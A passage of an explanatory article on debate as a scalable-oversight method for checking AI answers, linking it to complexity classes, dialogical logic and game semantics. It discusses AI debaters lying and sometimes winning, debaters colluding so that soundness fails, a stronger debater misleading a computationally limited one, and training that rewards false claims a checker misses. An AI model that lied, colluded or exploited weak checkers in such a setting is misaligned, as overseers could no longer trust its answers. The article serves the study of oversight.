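# Checking AI answers through adversarial debate and winning strategies

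## What would it take to certify an AI's answer without trusting the AI?

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for checking answers that are too hard for the person receiving them to check alone. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. It also draws on older theory. Logicians have used two-player games to explain truth and proof since the mid-twentieth century, and complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s how a weak party can check the claims of a powerful one it does not trust.

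When an AI's work is too expensive or too difficult to check directly, users want a reason to accept it that does not depend on the AI's honesty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long contract. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but it would be far too expensive for a lawyer to read the whole document each time the model needs feedback. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one, and even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the finished work directly.

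### Answers that anyone can check

For some questions such a reason is cheap. Take the formula

(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r)

and ask whether some choice of true and false for p, q and r makes the whole of it true. Logicians call such a choice a satisfying assignment. An AI system answers yes and supplies one: p true, q false, r true. The first bracket holds because p is true, the second because r is, and the third because q is false. Nothing in this check depends on where the assignment came from, and a habitual liar's assignment is as good as anyone else's if it passes. It is a certificate, meaning an object that a sceptic can check by fixed rules and that exists only if the claim is true. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use the same example to explain how an AI system could prove an answer to a person who could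 not have found it.

A "no" is harder to certify. With three variables, the sceptic can try all eight assignments, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every formula without a satisfying assignment. For some questions, both a "yes" and a "no" have short certificates. The number 13 certifies that 221 has a divisor between 2 and 15. The factorisation 13 × 17 certifies that 221 has no divisor between 2 and 12, since both factors are prime and a number has only one prime factorisation.

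Complexity theory classifies problems by resource requirements like these, and three of its classes matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines them in full.

- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input (n² or n³, say, as against 2ⁿ).
- NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
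- PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class contains the one before it. Most complexity theorists believe that each is also strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

Many questions that people would like to ask an AI system have no obvious short certificate. Irving and his co-authors use the board game Go as an example. If a very strong program names the best move in a position, a weaker player cannot judge the move. But a second copy of the program can reply with a countermove, and the two can alternate moves until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score.

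### The debate game of 2018

Their debate game extends this to questions in general. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

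Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side does not think another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. A debater who drops the line of argument and proposes Hawaii instead has conceded the point and should lose. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and each debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues hope that a path chosen by two strong adversaries is evidence about the whole tree.

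That hope rests on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they do not offer it as a theorem. If it does hold, they also hope that at equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can get close to such an equilibrium.

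The first evidence was modest and came from an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its lie during the game, so the size of the honest debater's advantage depended heavily on the rules. The paper also warned that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may never change the judge's mind. OpenAI's post announcing the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), conceded that there was no guarantee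 that debate would arrive at optimal play or at correct statements.

### A game in which the truth decides who can win

In a much smaller game, where the judge is not in doubt, Alice defends a formula and Bob attacks it. Each variable in the formula, such as x or y, can be true or false. Alice and Bob set the variables in the order they appear, with Bob choosing values for those that come with "for every" and Alice for those that come with "there is". Alice wins if the remaining condition holds, which anyone can work out once every variable has a value.

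The true formula "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" can be played as a game in which Bob chooses x and then Alice, who has seen his choice, chooses y. If Bob sets x to true, Alice wins by setting y to false, and if he sets x to false, she wins by setting y to true. Her rule of choosing the opposite of Bob's value is a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the other side does. The rule also shows why the formula is true, because it gives a suitable y for each x.

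The formula "for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true" is false. This time Bob has the winning strategy: he sets x to false, and no choice of y can help Alice. But if he sets x to true by mistake, Alice sets y to true and wins the play, even though the formula she defended is false.

The same rules work for formulas with any number of variables, but with many variables a strategy can be far larger than a play. If Bob and Alice take turns choosing values for 200 variables, one play consists of 200 choices. A table of Alice's replies would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries for her last move alone, one for each sequence of choices Bob might have made by then, so nobody could write her strategy down unless it followed a compact rule like the one above. Deciding which player has a winning strategy means deciding whether the formula is true, and Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973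 that this is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

One of the two players always has a winning strategy. Ernst Zermelo knew this about finite games in 1913, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* gives a short argument for it. Suppose Bob has no winning strategy from the present position. If it is his move, no move can give him one, because that move would have been the start of a winning strategy. If it is Alice's move, at least one of her options leaves him without one, since otherwise he would already have had one. Alice can therefore keep Bob without a winning strategy until the game ends, and since Bob has not won at that point, Alice has. They cannot both have winning strategies, because if they played them against each other, both would have to win.

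The argument works only for games without draws or chance in which the players can see every earlier move. If Bob secretly picks 0 or 1 and Alice wins by picking the same number, neither has a strategy that always wins. This matters for trained models because a debater with limited capacity may play a fully visible game as though part of it were hidden. Irving and colleagues give this as one reason they refer to equilibria rather than optimal play.

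Zermelo's result also applies to debates if the statements are limited in number and length and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. One of the debaters then has a winning strategy, but it may not be the one with the true answer. For example, if the judge always sides with whoever speaks last, the last speaker has a winning strategy on every question.

### Three meanings of "Alice won"

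A report that Alice won the debate can mean that she won one play, that a winning strategy exists for her side of the question, or that the AI system playing Alice has a winning strategy and is using it.

In the formula game, a winning strategy for Alice exists exactly when the formula is true, so showing that one exists proves the formula. Winning a single play does not prove it, as Bob's blunder shows. Showing that the system playing Alice has a winning strategy would also be enough, but it isn't necessary, since the formula can be true even if Alice has no idea how to defend it. Lechner and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work on debate in general. That work guarantees that the debater proposing an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is right, but they argue that this doesn't mean anyone can find the strategy or that a model will learn it.

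A debate shows the sceptic how Alice and Bob played, but certifying the answer requires knowing that Alice has a strategy that beats every reply. There seem to be two ways to support that claim, and both require more than a single transcript. Someone could produce Alice's strategy and demonstrate that it beats every reply, which would make the strategy a kind of proof. Or the sceptic could have good grounds for thinking that Bob played as well as anyone could and still lost.

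### Completeness, soundness and the human oracle

In the formula game, the scoring rule ties winning strategies to the truth. For any other game, somebody has to prove that this tie exists, and complexity theory provides the terms for stating what the proof must establish. The judge becomes a verifier, an algorithm that follows fixed, published rules. A prover is a powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definitions for a single prover. Completeness requires that for every true claim, some honest strategy gets the claim accepted. Soundness requires that for every false claim, no strategy, however clever or computationally demanding, gets the claim accepted with more than a small stated probability. In the simplest system with both properties, the prover sends an assignment that is supposed to satisfy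 a formula, and the verifier checks it. If a satisfying assignment exists, an honest prover can send it, and if none exists, the verifier will reject whatever the prover sends.

The definitions change when there are two provers. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, an honest Alice defending a true claim must win with at least some fixed probability above one half against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If the claim is false, an honest Bob must keep Alice's chance of winning below one half, whatever she does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. If the wrong side wins a third of the time and the runs are independent, the majority verdict of 101 runs is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help if the judge has a fixed prejudice, because the judge then makes the same mistake every time. Brown-Cohen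 and colleagues regard the definition as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. In the 2018 proposal this was a hope, but now the designer of a debate has to prove that its rules meet the definition.

This kind of soundness depends on Bob being a capable and honest opponent who attacks false claims. If he plays badly or colludes with Alice, the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues list three assumptions that debate requires: both systems have the right incentives to debate, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last, because it depends on the central claim from 2018.

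Nobody can write down rules that decide whether a contract clause is fair, so an algorithm that judges contracts needs another source of judgment. The theory provides an oracle, a black box that the parties can question but not inspect. Formally, it is a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and it stands for human judgment or sometimes for an outside source such as the web. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that when a debater consults the oracle in practice, a trained model is predicting from what it has learned how a person would answer, but when the verifier consults it, an actual person has to judge. Because the verifier's queries take human effort, a good protocol needs very few of them.

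The formal analyses that model people this way treat human judgments as correct by definition, a limitation that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies. A proof of soundness then guarantees that, except with the stated probability, an accepted answer agrees with what people's judgments imply when combined by the agreed procedure. If people reliably misread a certain kind of clause, the oracle's answers will have the same error, and a contract containing that clause can still pass a sound debate.

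## When is a winning strategy a proof?

In the formula game, Alice's winning strategy shows that the formula is true because every play ends in a condition anyone can check. Many arguments never reach such a condition. For example, two people can argue about whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing whether the premises are true. The German philosopher and mathematician Paul Lorenzen proposed a game for such arguments in 1958 and developed it with Kuno Lorenz. A proponent defends a thesis, an opponent attacks it, and neither player checks basic statements against the facts. A winning strategy for the proponent is still a proof in the strict sense, and therefore a certificate.

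### The rules of attack and defence

Each logical word has a rule for how one player can attack a statement built with it and how the other can defend that statement. The table below follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*.

| Statement | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The attacker picks one half | The defender states that half |
| A or B | The attacker asks which | The defender picks one half and states it |
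| A implies B | The attacker states A | The defender states B |
| not A | The attacker states A | None |
| Every x has property F | The attacker picks an object | The defender states that this object has F |
| Some x has property F | The attacker asks which | The defender picks an object and states that it has F |

Both players use the same table. Much of the meaning of words like "and" and "or" lies in which player chooses the half to be defended. The attacker chooses when the claim is "A and B", because the defender must be ready to defend either half, but the defender chooses when it is "A or B", because one half is enough. "Every" and "some" differ in the same way.

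A further set of rules governs the play as a whole. These are the rules for intuitionistic logic, a stricter relative of ordinary logic:

- The proponent opens by stating the thesis, and the players then take turns.
- The proponent may state an atomic statement (one with no logical words in it, such as p) only if the opponent has already stated it. The opponent has no such restriction.
- If several attacks are waiting for an answer, a player may answer only the most recent.
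- A player may answer each attack only once.
- The opponent may attack each of the proponent's statements only once.

The proponent wins if the opponent runs out of legal moves.

Suppose the thesis is "(p and q) implies p". The opponent attacks it by stating "p and q". The proponent wants to answer with p, but she can't yet, because the opponent has not stated p by itself. So she attacks "p and q" by asking for the left half, and he has to state p. She then repeats p as her answer to his first attack, and he has no move left. Her win doesn't depend on what p is about, because the restriction on atomic statements forces her to build her whole case from what he has granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) traces this idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which the best ground for a claim in an argument is that the other side has already conceded it, or that it follows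 from such concessions.

### Who wins "p or not p"?

The law of excluded middle is the principle that "p or not p" holds for every statement p. It is a law of classical logic, which most mathematics uses. In intuitionistic logic, the meaning of "or", "not" and the other logical words is defined by what counts as a proof instead of by truth values. To prove "A or B", one has to prove A or prove B. If p is an unsolved problem, nobody may be able to prove either p or "not p", so excluded middle is not a general law of intuitionistic logic. Every theorem of intuitionistic logic is still a theorem of classical logic.

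The game reproduces this disagreement. The proponent states "p or not p", and the opponent asks which. She cannot state p, because he has not stated it, so she answers "not p". He attacks that by stating p. This would now let her state p too, but she has already used her one answer to his question. The table gives no defence for a negation, and p contains no logical word for her to attack, so she loses. None of these moves involved a real choice, so she could not have done better.

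Logicians get classical logic by keeping the table and relaxing two of the other rules for the proponent only. She may now answer any earlier attack, and may answer the same attack more than once. The play goes as before until the opponent states p. She then returns to his question and changes her answer to p. He has no legal move, and she has a winning strategy.

The proponent needs permission to answer the same attack twice to win excluded middle, and permission to answer older attacks to win another classical law, "(not not p) implies p". In the second game, the opponent attacks by stating "not not p", the proponent attacks that by stating "not p", and he attacks her statement with p. She could now answer his first attack with p, but the intuitionistic rules let her answer only his latest attack, and an attack on a negation has no answer. She wins "not (p and not p)" under both the classical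 and the intuitionistic rules. The opponent attacks by stating "p and not p", she asks for each half in turn, and she uses his p to attack his "not p". She has to attack one statement twice to do this, which the intuitionistic rules also allow.

A claim that the proponent has a winning strategy is therefore incomplete without the rules, because the same thesis and table of attacks can give a different result under different rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that dialogues as such cannot serve as a foundation for intuitionistic logic, since a small change in the rules gives classical logic instead. Anyone who wants such a foundation has to justify the restrictions that produce intuitionistic logic. Other changes to the rules give modal logics, which deal with necessity and possibility.

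In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the freedom to change an answer helped the liar. In Lorenzen's game, the same freedom lets the proponent win theses that classical logicians consider true and intuitionists do not accept. Whether players should be allowed to change an answer depends on what a win is supposed to establish.

### Turning a strategy into a proof

Lorenzen and his followers took a long time to find rules that match intuitionistic logic exactly. According to *Proofs and Strategies* (Karlsson, 2020), Walter Felscher gave the first correct proof of the match in 1985. He showed that a formula is provable in intuitionistic logic exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. His argument also provides algorithms for turning any winning strategy into a proof and any proof into a winning strategy. A corresponding theorem holds for the classical rules.

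These proofs are written in the sequent calculus, a system that the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935. Each line is a sequent, which consists of two lists of statements separated by the sign ⊢. It means that if every statement on the left holds, then at least one on the right holds. A proof starts from sequents that are obvious because the same atomic statement appears on both sides, and derives its conclusion from them by fixed rules.

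Sørensen and Urzyczyn's *Sequent Calculus, Dialogues, and Cut-Elimination* gives a direct translation for classical propositional logic, the part of classical logic without "every" and "some". At any position in a dialogue, everything the opponent has stated goes on the left, and what the proponent may state goes on the right. The right side holds the thesis at the start and later the possible answers to the opponent's attacks.

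One of their examples is the formula ((p → p) → q) → q, where → means "implies". Let A be short for (p → p) → q, so the thesis is A → q. The opponent must begin by stating A. The proponent cannot yet answer with q, so she attacks A by stating its first half, p → p. The opponent now has two options. If he answers her attack with q, she repeats q as her answer to his opening attack and wins. If he attacks p → p by stating p, she answers with p and wins. Her strategy is a tree with two branches, and each position where she has to move corresponds to a sequent. The table omits the thesis from the right-hand side once she has stated it, because she never needs it again.

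| Position | Sequent |
|---|---|
| Start of the play | ⊢ A → q |
| The opponent has stated A | A ⊢ q |
| He has then answered her attack with q | A, q ⊢ q |
| He has instead attacked p → p by stating p | A, p ⊢ p, q |

The table is a derivation when read from the bottom up. The two lowest sequents are starting points, because q appears on both sides of one and p on both sides of the other. From A, p ⊢ p, q, the rule for proving an implication gives A ⊢ p → p, q. The rule for using an implication combines this with A, q ⊢ q to give A ⊢ q, because either q already holds, or p → p holds and A then gives q. Applying the rule for proving an implication again gives the thesis, ⊢ A → q. Sørensen and Urzyczyn's calculus merges the two middle steps into one, so that every inference corresponds to exactly one move by the proponent.

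Translating the proof back into a strategy starts at the conclusion. The last inference introduced A → q on the right, so the proponent states it, and the sequent above shows the opponent's attack. The next inference up uses A on the left, so the proponent attacks A, and the two sequents above it show the opponent's two possible replies. At a starting sequent, the proponent states the atomic statement that appears on both sides. Sørensen and Urzyczyn must first remove inferences that lead back to the same sequent, because copying them could make the proponent repeat her thesis when the rules forbid it.

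The sequents also show how the two logics differ. In the classical translation, old answers stay on the right. After the opponent asks about "p or not p", the sequent is ⊢ p, not p. After he attacks "not p" by stating p, it becomes p ⊢ p, not p, which is a valid starting point. In the intuitionistic version, each new attack replaces the right-hand side with only the answers to that attack. An attack on "not p" has no answers, so the right-hand side is empty and the derivation cannot continue.

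Claims about "every" or "some" object can make a strategy too large to write out. A proponent who states that every x has property F must have a reply for any object the opponent picks, so her strategy can have infinitely many branches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual remedy, which is to have the strategy cover only an attack with a fresh variable about which the opponent has granted nothing. If she can win against that attack, the same moves win for every object, so the strategy becomes a finite tree, as a certificate has to be.

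Checking such a tree is routine, but finding one may be hard. *Dialogues for proof search* (Alama, 2014) describes Kuno, a theorem prover that searches for the proponent's winning strategies. In a first test on 22 problems from a standard library of propositional formulas, Kuno found a strategy for all seven theorems. It settled only one of the 15 formulas that were not theorems, and reached a limit or crashed on the rest. One obstacle was that the opponent could often repeat moves forever. Banning repeated moves let Kuno settle most of the remaining problems, although Alama could not prove that the ban never removes a winning strategy. For formulas with "every" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide validity in all cases. A thesis may therefore be valid even if a long search finds no winning strategy to certify it.

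### Does every winning strategy come from a proof?

Felscher's theorem matches the existence of a strategy with the existence of a proof. A closer match, which Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2013) call full completeness, would pair individual strategies with individual proofs. Their paper *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, first issued as a technical report in 1992, proves full completeness for a fragment of linear logic, which treats a premise as a resource that an argument cannot freely copy or discard.

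They combine games by placing them side by side. In one kind of combination only the opponent may switch between the boards, and in the other only the player trying to prove the formula may. They illustrate the second kind with chess. Someone who plays Karpov on one board and Kasparov on the other, with white in one game and black in the other, can copy each champion's moves onto the other board. If draws are impossible, this is certain to beat one of them, and it requires no chess skill. The strategy works for every game A and corresponds to the axiom "A or not A", where the "or" lets the player keep both boards open instead of choosing one.

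In an earlier game semantics by Andreas Blass, the player had winning strategies for some formulas that linear logic cannot prove. Abramsky and Jagadeesan closed this gap by changing the games and counting only strategies that are history-free and uniform. In a history-free strategy, each move depends only on the opponent's last move. A uniform strategy works the same way whatever games stand in for the atomic statements. Every winning strategy that meets both conditions comes from exactly one proof in a standard form. The result covers only the multiplicative fragment of linear logic, and it needs an extra rule, called Mix, which allows two unrelated proofs to be combined. So whether a winning strategy is a proof can depend on both the rules of play and which strategies count.

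In *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory*, Forster, Kirst and Wehr (2020) examined how much must be assumed to prove that winning strategies match proofs in ordinary first-order logic. Constructive type theory is a foundation for mathematics in which a proof that something exists includes a method for computing it. Gödel's completeness theorem states that every formula true under all interpretations has a proof, but his argument does not show how to compute the proof from the formula's truth. It needs extra principles, including Markov's principle, which states that a computation halts if it cannot run forever. Forster and colleagues proved the dialogue version of the theorem for intuitionistic logic without any such principle. They wrote all their results in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof, so the translation from strategies to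 proofs is itself a program whose correctness has been checked by machine.

They also gave a simpler, formal proof of another of Felscher's results, on how much freedom the opponent needs. One version of the game lets the opponent return to earlier points, while the other requires an immediate reaction to the proponent's latest move. The proponent has a winning strategy in one version exactly when she has one in the other, but strategies are much easier to write down in the stricter version.

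### A debate between a proof and a counter-proof

Mathematicians usually prove a theorem by first proving lemmas and then using them. In the sequent calculus, this step is the cut rule, which combines a proof of a statement with a proof that relies on it. Gentzen showed that a procedure called cut elimination can turn any proof that uses cuts into one that doesn't, though the result can be enormously longer. Karlsson describes how composing two strategies in a game corresponds to applying the cut rule. The original dialogue tradition had no formal account of such composition.

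*Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) explains cut elimination as a debate about the lemma. In Coquand's game, unlike Lorenzen's, each atomic statement is true or false, as in other games about truth in a fixed model. As in the classical dialogues, the player defending a formula may take back earlier choices.

Suppose f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and the lemma is that f has a minimum, meaning some n satisfies f(n) ≤ f(m) for every m. One strategy defends the lemma by guessing. The player proposes n = 0 and, whenever the opponent names an m with f(m) < f(n), proposes that m instead. This strategy wins because the values of f are natural numbers, which cannot keep falling forever. In a second strategy, a player uses the lemma to find a number u with f(u) ≤ f(u + 1) by asking for the minimum n and comparing f(n) with f(n + 1).

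Coquand plays the two strategies against each other on a function whose first values are 10, 8, 3, 27. The defender of the lemma proposes 0, and the opponent objects that f(1) is smaller. The defender switches to 1, and the opponent objects that f(2) is smaller. The defender switches to 2. Since f(3) is 27, the opponent has no objection and announces u = 2. The debate has produced a specific answer that no longer depends on the lemma.

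However, the defender has not found the minimum. If f(4) is 0, for example, then 2 was the wrong choice, and the exchange stopped before anyone noticed. Under classical rules, a winning strategy can show that an object exists even if the defender never names the right one. A won play therefore doesn't reveal where the minimum is, even if the winner followed a perfect strategy.

Gentzen's theorem corresponds to the fact that such debates always end. This is far from obvious, because both sides may change their minds and return to earlier points. Coquand first published his own argument for it in 1992. He now adds an unpublished observation by the logician Stefano Berardi that if such a debate did go on forever, exactly one player would be responsible.

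Berardi's other observation concerns opponents with limited abilities. Coquand compares it with a simpler example by Sergei Soloviev, in which the defender of a false statement wins. Let f be the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, meaning every function computable by a program whose loops all have a length fixed in advance. The statement "there is an x such that every y is at most f(x)" is false, because y = f(x) + 1 refutes any choice of x. But suppose the opponent can use only primitive recursive strategies. The defender tries x = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and the opponent answers each with a number y. These answers grow no faster than a primitive recursive function, so eventually one of them is at most f(x), and the defender wins.

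Coquand comments that a player with more computing resources can lead the other into believing a false statement. Felscher's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a strategy counts as winning only if it beats every possible opponent. The theorem still holds if the opponent must respond at once, but it fails if what he can compute is limited. This concern applies to AI debaters because they are always limited in what they can compute.

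### Why should winning have anything to do with truth?

In Lorenzen's game the atomic statements have no content. One way to give them content is to add rules about particular subjects that link these statements, such as a rule that allows one to infer "Amber is a vixen" from "Amber is a fox" and "Amber is female". *Inferentialist Game Semantics* (Waddington, Gheorghiu and Pym, 2026) builds a game from such rules. Its title refers to inferentialism, the view that the meaning of a word lies in the inferences people make with it.

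In the corresponding game, the opponent asks for a justification of "Amber is a vixen" and grants that Amber is a fox and is female. The proponent invokes the rule that a female fox is a vixen. The opponent questions each premise, the proponent answers with what the opponent has granted, and the opponent concedes the conclusion. Waddington and colleagues proved that an atomic statement follows from a set of such rules exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy in the game the rules define. They then extended the result to all of intuitionistic propositional logic. The result establishes only that a winning strategy exists exactly when a derivation does, and they leave pairing individual strategies with individual derivations to future work.

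Their treatment of "or" departs from Lorenzen's table. In their game, the proponent can hold "A or B" without being able to defend either half, just as someone with a lottery ticket may know that some ticket will win but be unable to tell an opponent which one. She only needs to be able to reach outright every atomic goal that she could reach from A and could also reach from B. They also remark that the opponent has no aims of his own and that the game resembles solitaire more than chess. A winning strategy already contains a reply to every move he could make, so checking it requires no actual opponent.

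But the game does not check whether its rules about foxes are true. If someone added a rule that every fox is a vixen, the proponent would have a winning strategy for a false conclusion about every male fox. The theorem would still be correct, since the conclusion follows from the rules.

Philosophers raised a more general form of this problem much earlier. Wilfrid Hodges and Erik Krabbe took opposite sides in *Dialogue Foundations* (2001), an exchange on whether dialogues can provide a foundation for logic. Hodges objects that the games do not explain why winning should bear on truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games, he argues that a player's wish to win explains something only if we understand what the player achieves by winning. Otherwise the contest is a colourful description of a proof that logicians could have defined without it. Hodges also doubts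 that the players oppose each other and, according to the encyclopedia, thinks that some attacks help the adversary. Excluded middle seems to be an example. Under the classical rules, the opponent loses because his attack on "not p" gives the proponent the p she needs. A real critic who doubted the thesis might prefer to say nothing.

Krabbe defended the dialogues. In the tradition that he and Else Barth established in 1982, a dialogue is a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion by rules that both parties accept, and logic describes regularities in actual arguments. On this view, a proponent who wins shows that a critic who accepts the rules cannot consistently keep resisting her thesis. That gives the contest a purpose, but it does not make the thesis true, because two people can agree on bad rules or grant each other false premises.

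For pure logic, Nicolas Clerbout proved in 2014 that the proponent has a winning strategy under the classical rules exactly when the thesis is true under every interpretation of its atomic statements. Hodges's point still partly holds, because the link between winning and truth comes from comparing the game with a separate account of truth, not from the game itself. If the thesis is that certain premises imply a conclusion, a winning strategy proves only the implication, and someone still has to find out whether the premises are true.

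## How much does a single won debate show?

Lorenzen's players never find out whether their premises are true. In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed games that end with a check of the facts. The players agree on a model, which is a collection of objects and the facts about them, and then argue about whether a sentence is true in it.

### Truth in one model

Alice defends the sentence and Bob attacks it. The formula game is a special case of this game. As in Lorenzen's table, Bob chooses for "and" and "every", and Alice chooses for "or" and "some". At "not A" they swap sides, so Alice attacks A and Bob defends it. Every move leaves a simpler sentence, until only an atomic statement remains and the players look up whether it is true. According to *Dialogue Semantics versus Game Theoretical Semantics*, Hintikka described his own games as "seeking and finding" and Lorenzen's dialogues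 as "parlour games".

Xu (2024), in *Linear logic and game semantics*, describes a game in which Alice defends the sentence "for every natural number there is a greater one" against Bob. Bob names 5, and Alice answers 6 and wins because 6 is greater. If she had answered 4, she would have lost even though the sentence is true. If she always adds one to Bob's number, she wins every play. Xu compares a single win to proving a special case of a theorem, and a winning strategy to proving the theorem itself. The order of moves also matters. When Alice defends "there is a number greater than every number", she has to name her number first, and Bob wins by naming the same one.

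The original sentence is true of the natural numbers but false in a model that contains only 1, 2 and 3, because Bob can name 3. In general, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in the chosen model. For infinite models, proving this requires the axiom of choice, because a strategy must pick one reply even where several would work.

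Even a strategy as short as "add one" needs a proof that it always works before a sceptic can treat it as a certificate. Here the proof is simply that n + 1 is greater than n.

### From one model to every model

A sentence is valid if it is true in every model. "p or not p" is valid in classical logic, and Alice can win Hintikka's game for it in any model by choosing whichever half is true. But to choose, she has to check whether p is true in that model, and a proof that the sentence is valid can't depend on such a check.

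*From Semantic Games to Analytic Calculi* (Freiman, 2024) describes a "disjunctive game" in which Alice and Bob play on all models at once without seeing any of them. To make up for this, Alice may copy the current position, play the copies separately and decide which to continue next. She wins if, for every model, at least one of her copies ends in a win.

For "p or not p", the proponent makes one copy of the game, so there are two to play. She chooses p in one and "not p" in the other, where the players swap sides and she attacks p. She wins the game in which she defends p in models where p is true, and the game in which she attacks p in all other models, but she never learns which one she won. The classical version of Lorenzen's game also let the proponent answer the same question twice, which seemed to let her take back a mistake. The reason for the second answer is clearer in Freiman's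 game, because each answer is right in some models and she has to cover all of them.

These strategies translate into sequents much as Lorenzen's do. The statements Alice attacks go on the left and those she defends go on the right, so the play above ends at p ⊢ p. Copying a position corresponds to the rule that lets a proof use a statement more than once. Freiman shows that every winning strategy for Alice can be turned into a proof in a version of Gentzen's calculus, and every such proof into a winning strategy. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when she could win Hintikka's game in every model.

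If the sentence is not valid, the game produces a counterexample. Suppose Alice defends "p or q". The best she can do is make a copy and defend p in one and q in the other. She loses both in a model where p and q are both false.

In *Reasoning About Group Polarization* (2024), Freiman, Olarte and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a logic about friends and enemies in a social network. In their proof, Alice's best strategy is to keep making copies until she has tried all her options. If Bob can still avoid losing, the atomic statements reached during play describe a network in which her sentence is false. Fermüller, Lang and Pavlova had already used this method for a logic in which statements can be partly true.

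Another game tests only whether a story is consistent. In the version Väänänen (2022) describes in *The Strategic Balance of Games in Logic*, a doubter questions a defender who claims that some model makes a sentence true. The defender may have such a model in mind or may only be pretending. The doubter wins if the defender's answers contradict each other. Otherwise the defender wins, even if the questioning goes on forever. A winning strategy for the doubter yields a finite tree in which every branch ends in a contradiction, and Väänänen treats this tree as a kind of proof that the sentence is false in every model. A winning strategy for the defender shows much less about the actual world, because a consistent story can still be false.

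### What is one win worth?

Suppose Alice claims that every natural number is the sum of three squares, with 0 allowed as a square. Bob names a number and she has to produce the squares. If he names 14, she answers 9 + 4 + 1 and wins. But her claim is false, since no three squares add up to 7. The numbers that fail are those of the form 4ᵃ(8b + 7), such as 7, 15, 23 and 28, by a theorem of Adrien-Marie Legendre. One sixth of all numbers have this form, so a capable Alice wins about five plays in six if Bob picks at random from a long range, but she always loses if he picks 7.

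The value of a win therefore depends on how likely Bob is to find a flaw when there is one. Call this probability f. Suppose that a true claim always wins, and that before the debate the sceptic considers the claim as likely to be true as false. A false claim wins with probability 1 − f, so after a win the probability that the claim is true is

½ ÷ (½ + ½(1 − f)) = 1/(2 − f).

If Bob finds nine flaws in ten, the probability that the answer is correct after a won debate is about 0.91. If he finds one in ten, it is 0.53, barely higher than before the debate. The Bob who picks numbers at random finds one in six, which gives 0.55. A single win is conclusive only if Bob never misses a flaw.

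The starting odds matter as much as Bob's skill. If only one claim in ten is true, a win against the Bob who finds nine flaws in ten leaves a 0.53 probability that the claim is true, the same as a win against the weak Bob when the starting odds are even.

The formula also assumes that Alice never loses with a true claim, although she might, as when she answered 4 to Bob's 5. If a true claim wins with probability w, then starting from even odds, the probability that a winning claim is true becomes w/(w + 1 − f). A win is therefore no evidence either way if true and false claims win equally often, and it is evidence against the claim if false claims win more often.

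Estimating f is also difficult. One could give Bob a set of claims with known flaws and count how many he finds, but this would only measure his average success on that set. If training rewards Alice for winning, it also rewards her for making false claims that Bob tends to miss. His success rate could then be much higher on ordinary mistakes than on the claims he has to judge.

### Does it help to repeat the debate?

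Repeating the debate helps a lot if Bob's misses are independent, meaning that missing the flaw once makes him no more likely to miss it again. A false claim then wins k debates in a row with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. Even if Bob finds only one flaw in ten, 44 straight wins for Alice would raise the probability that her claim is true to 0.99.

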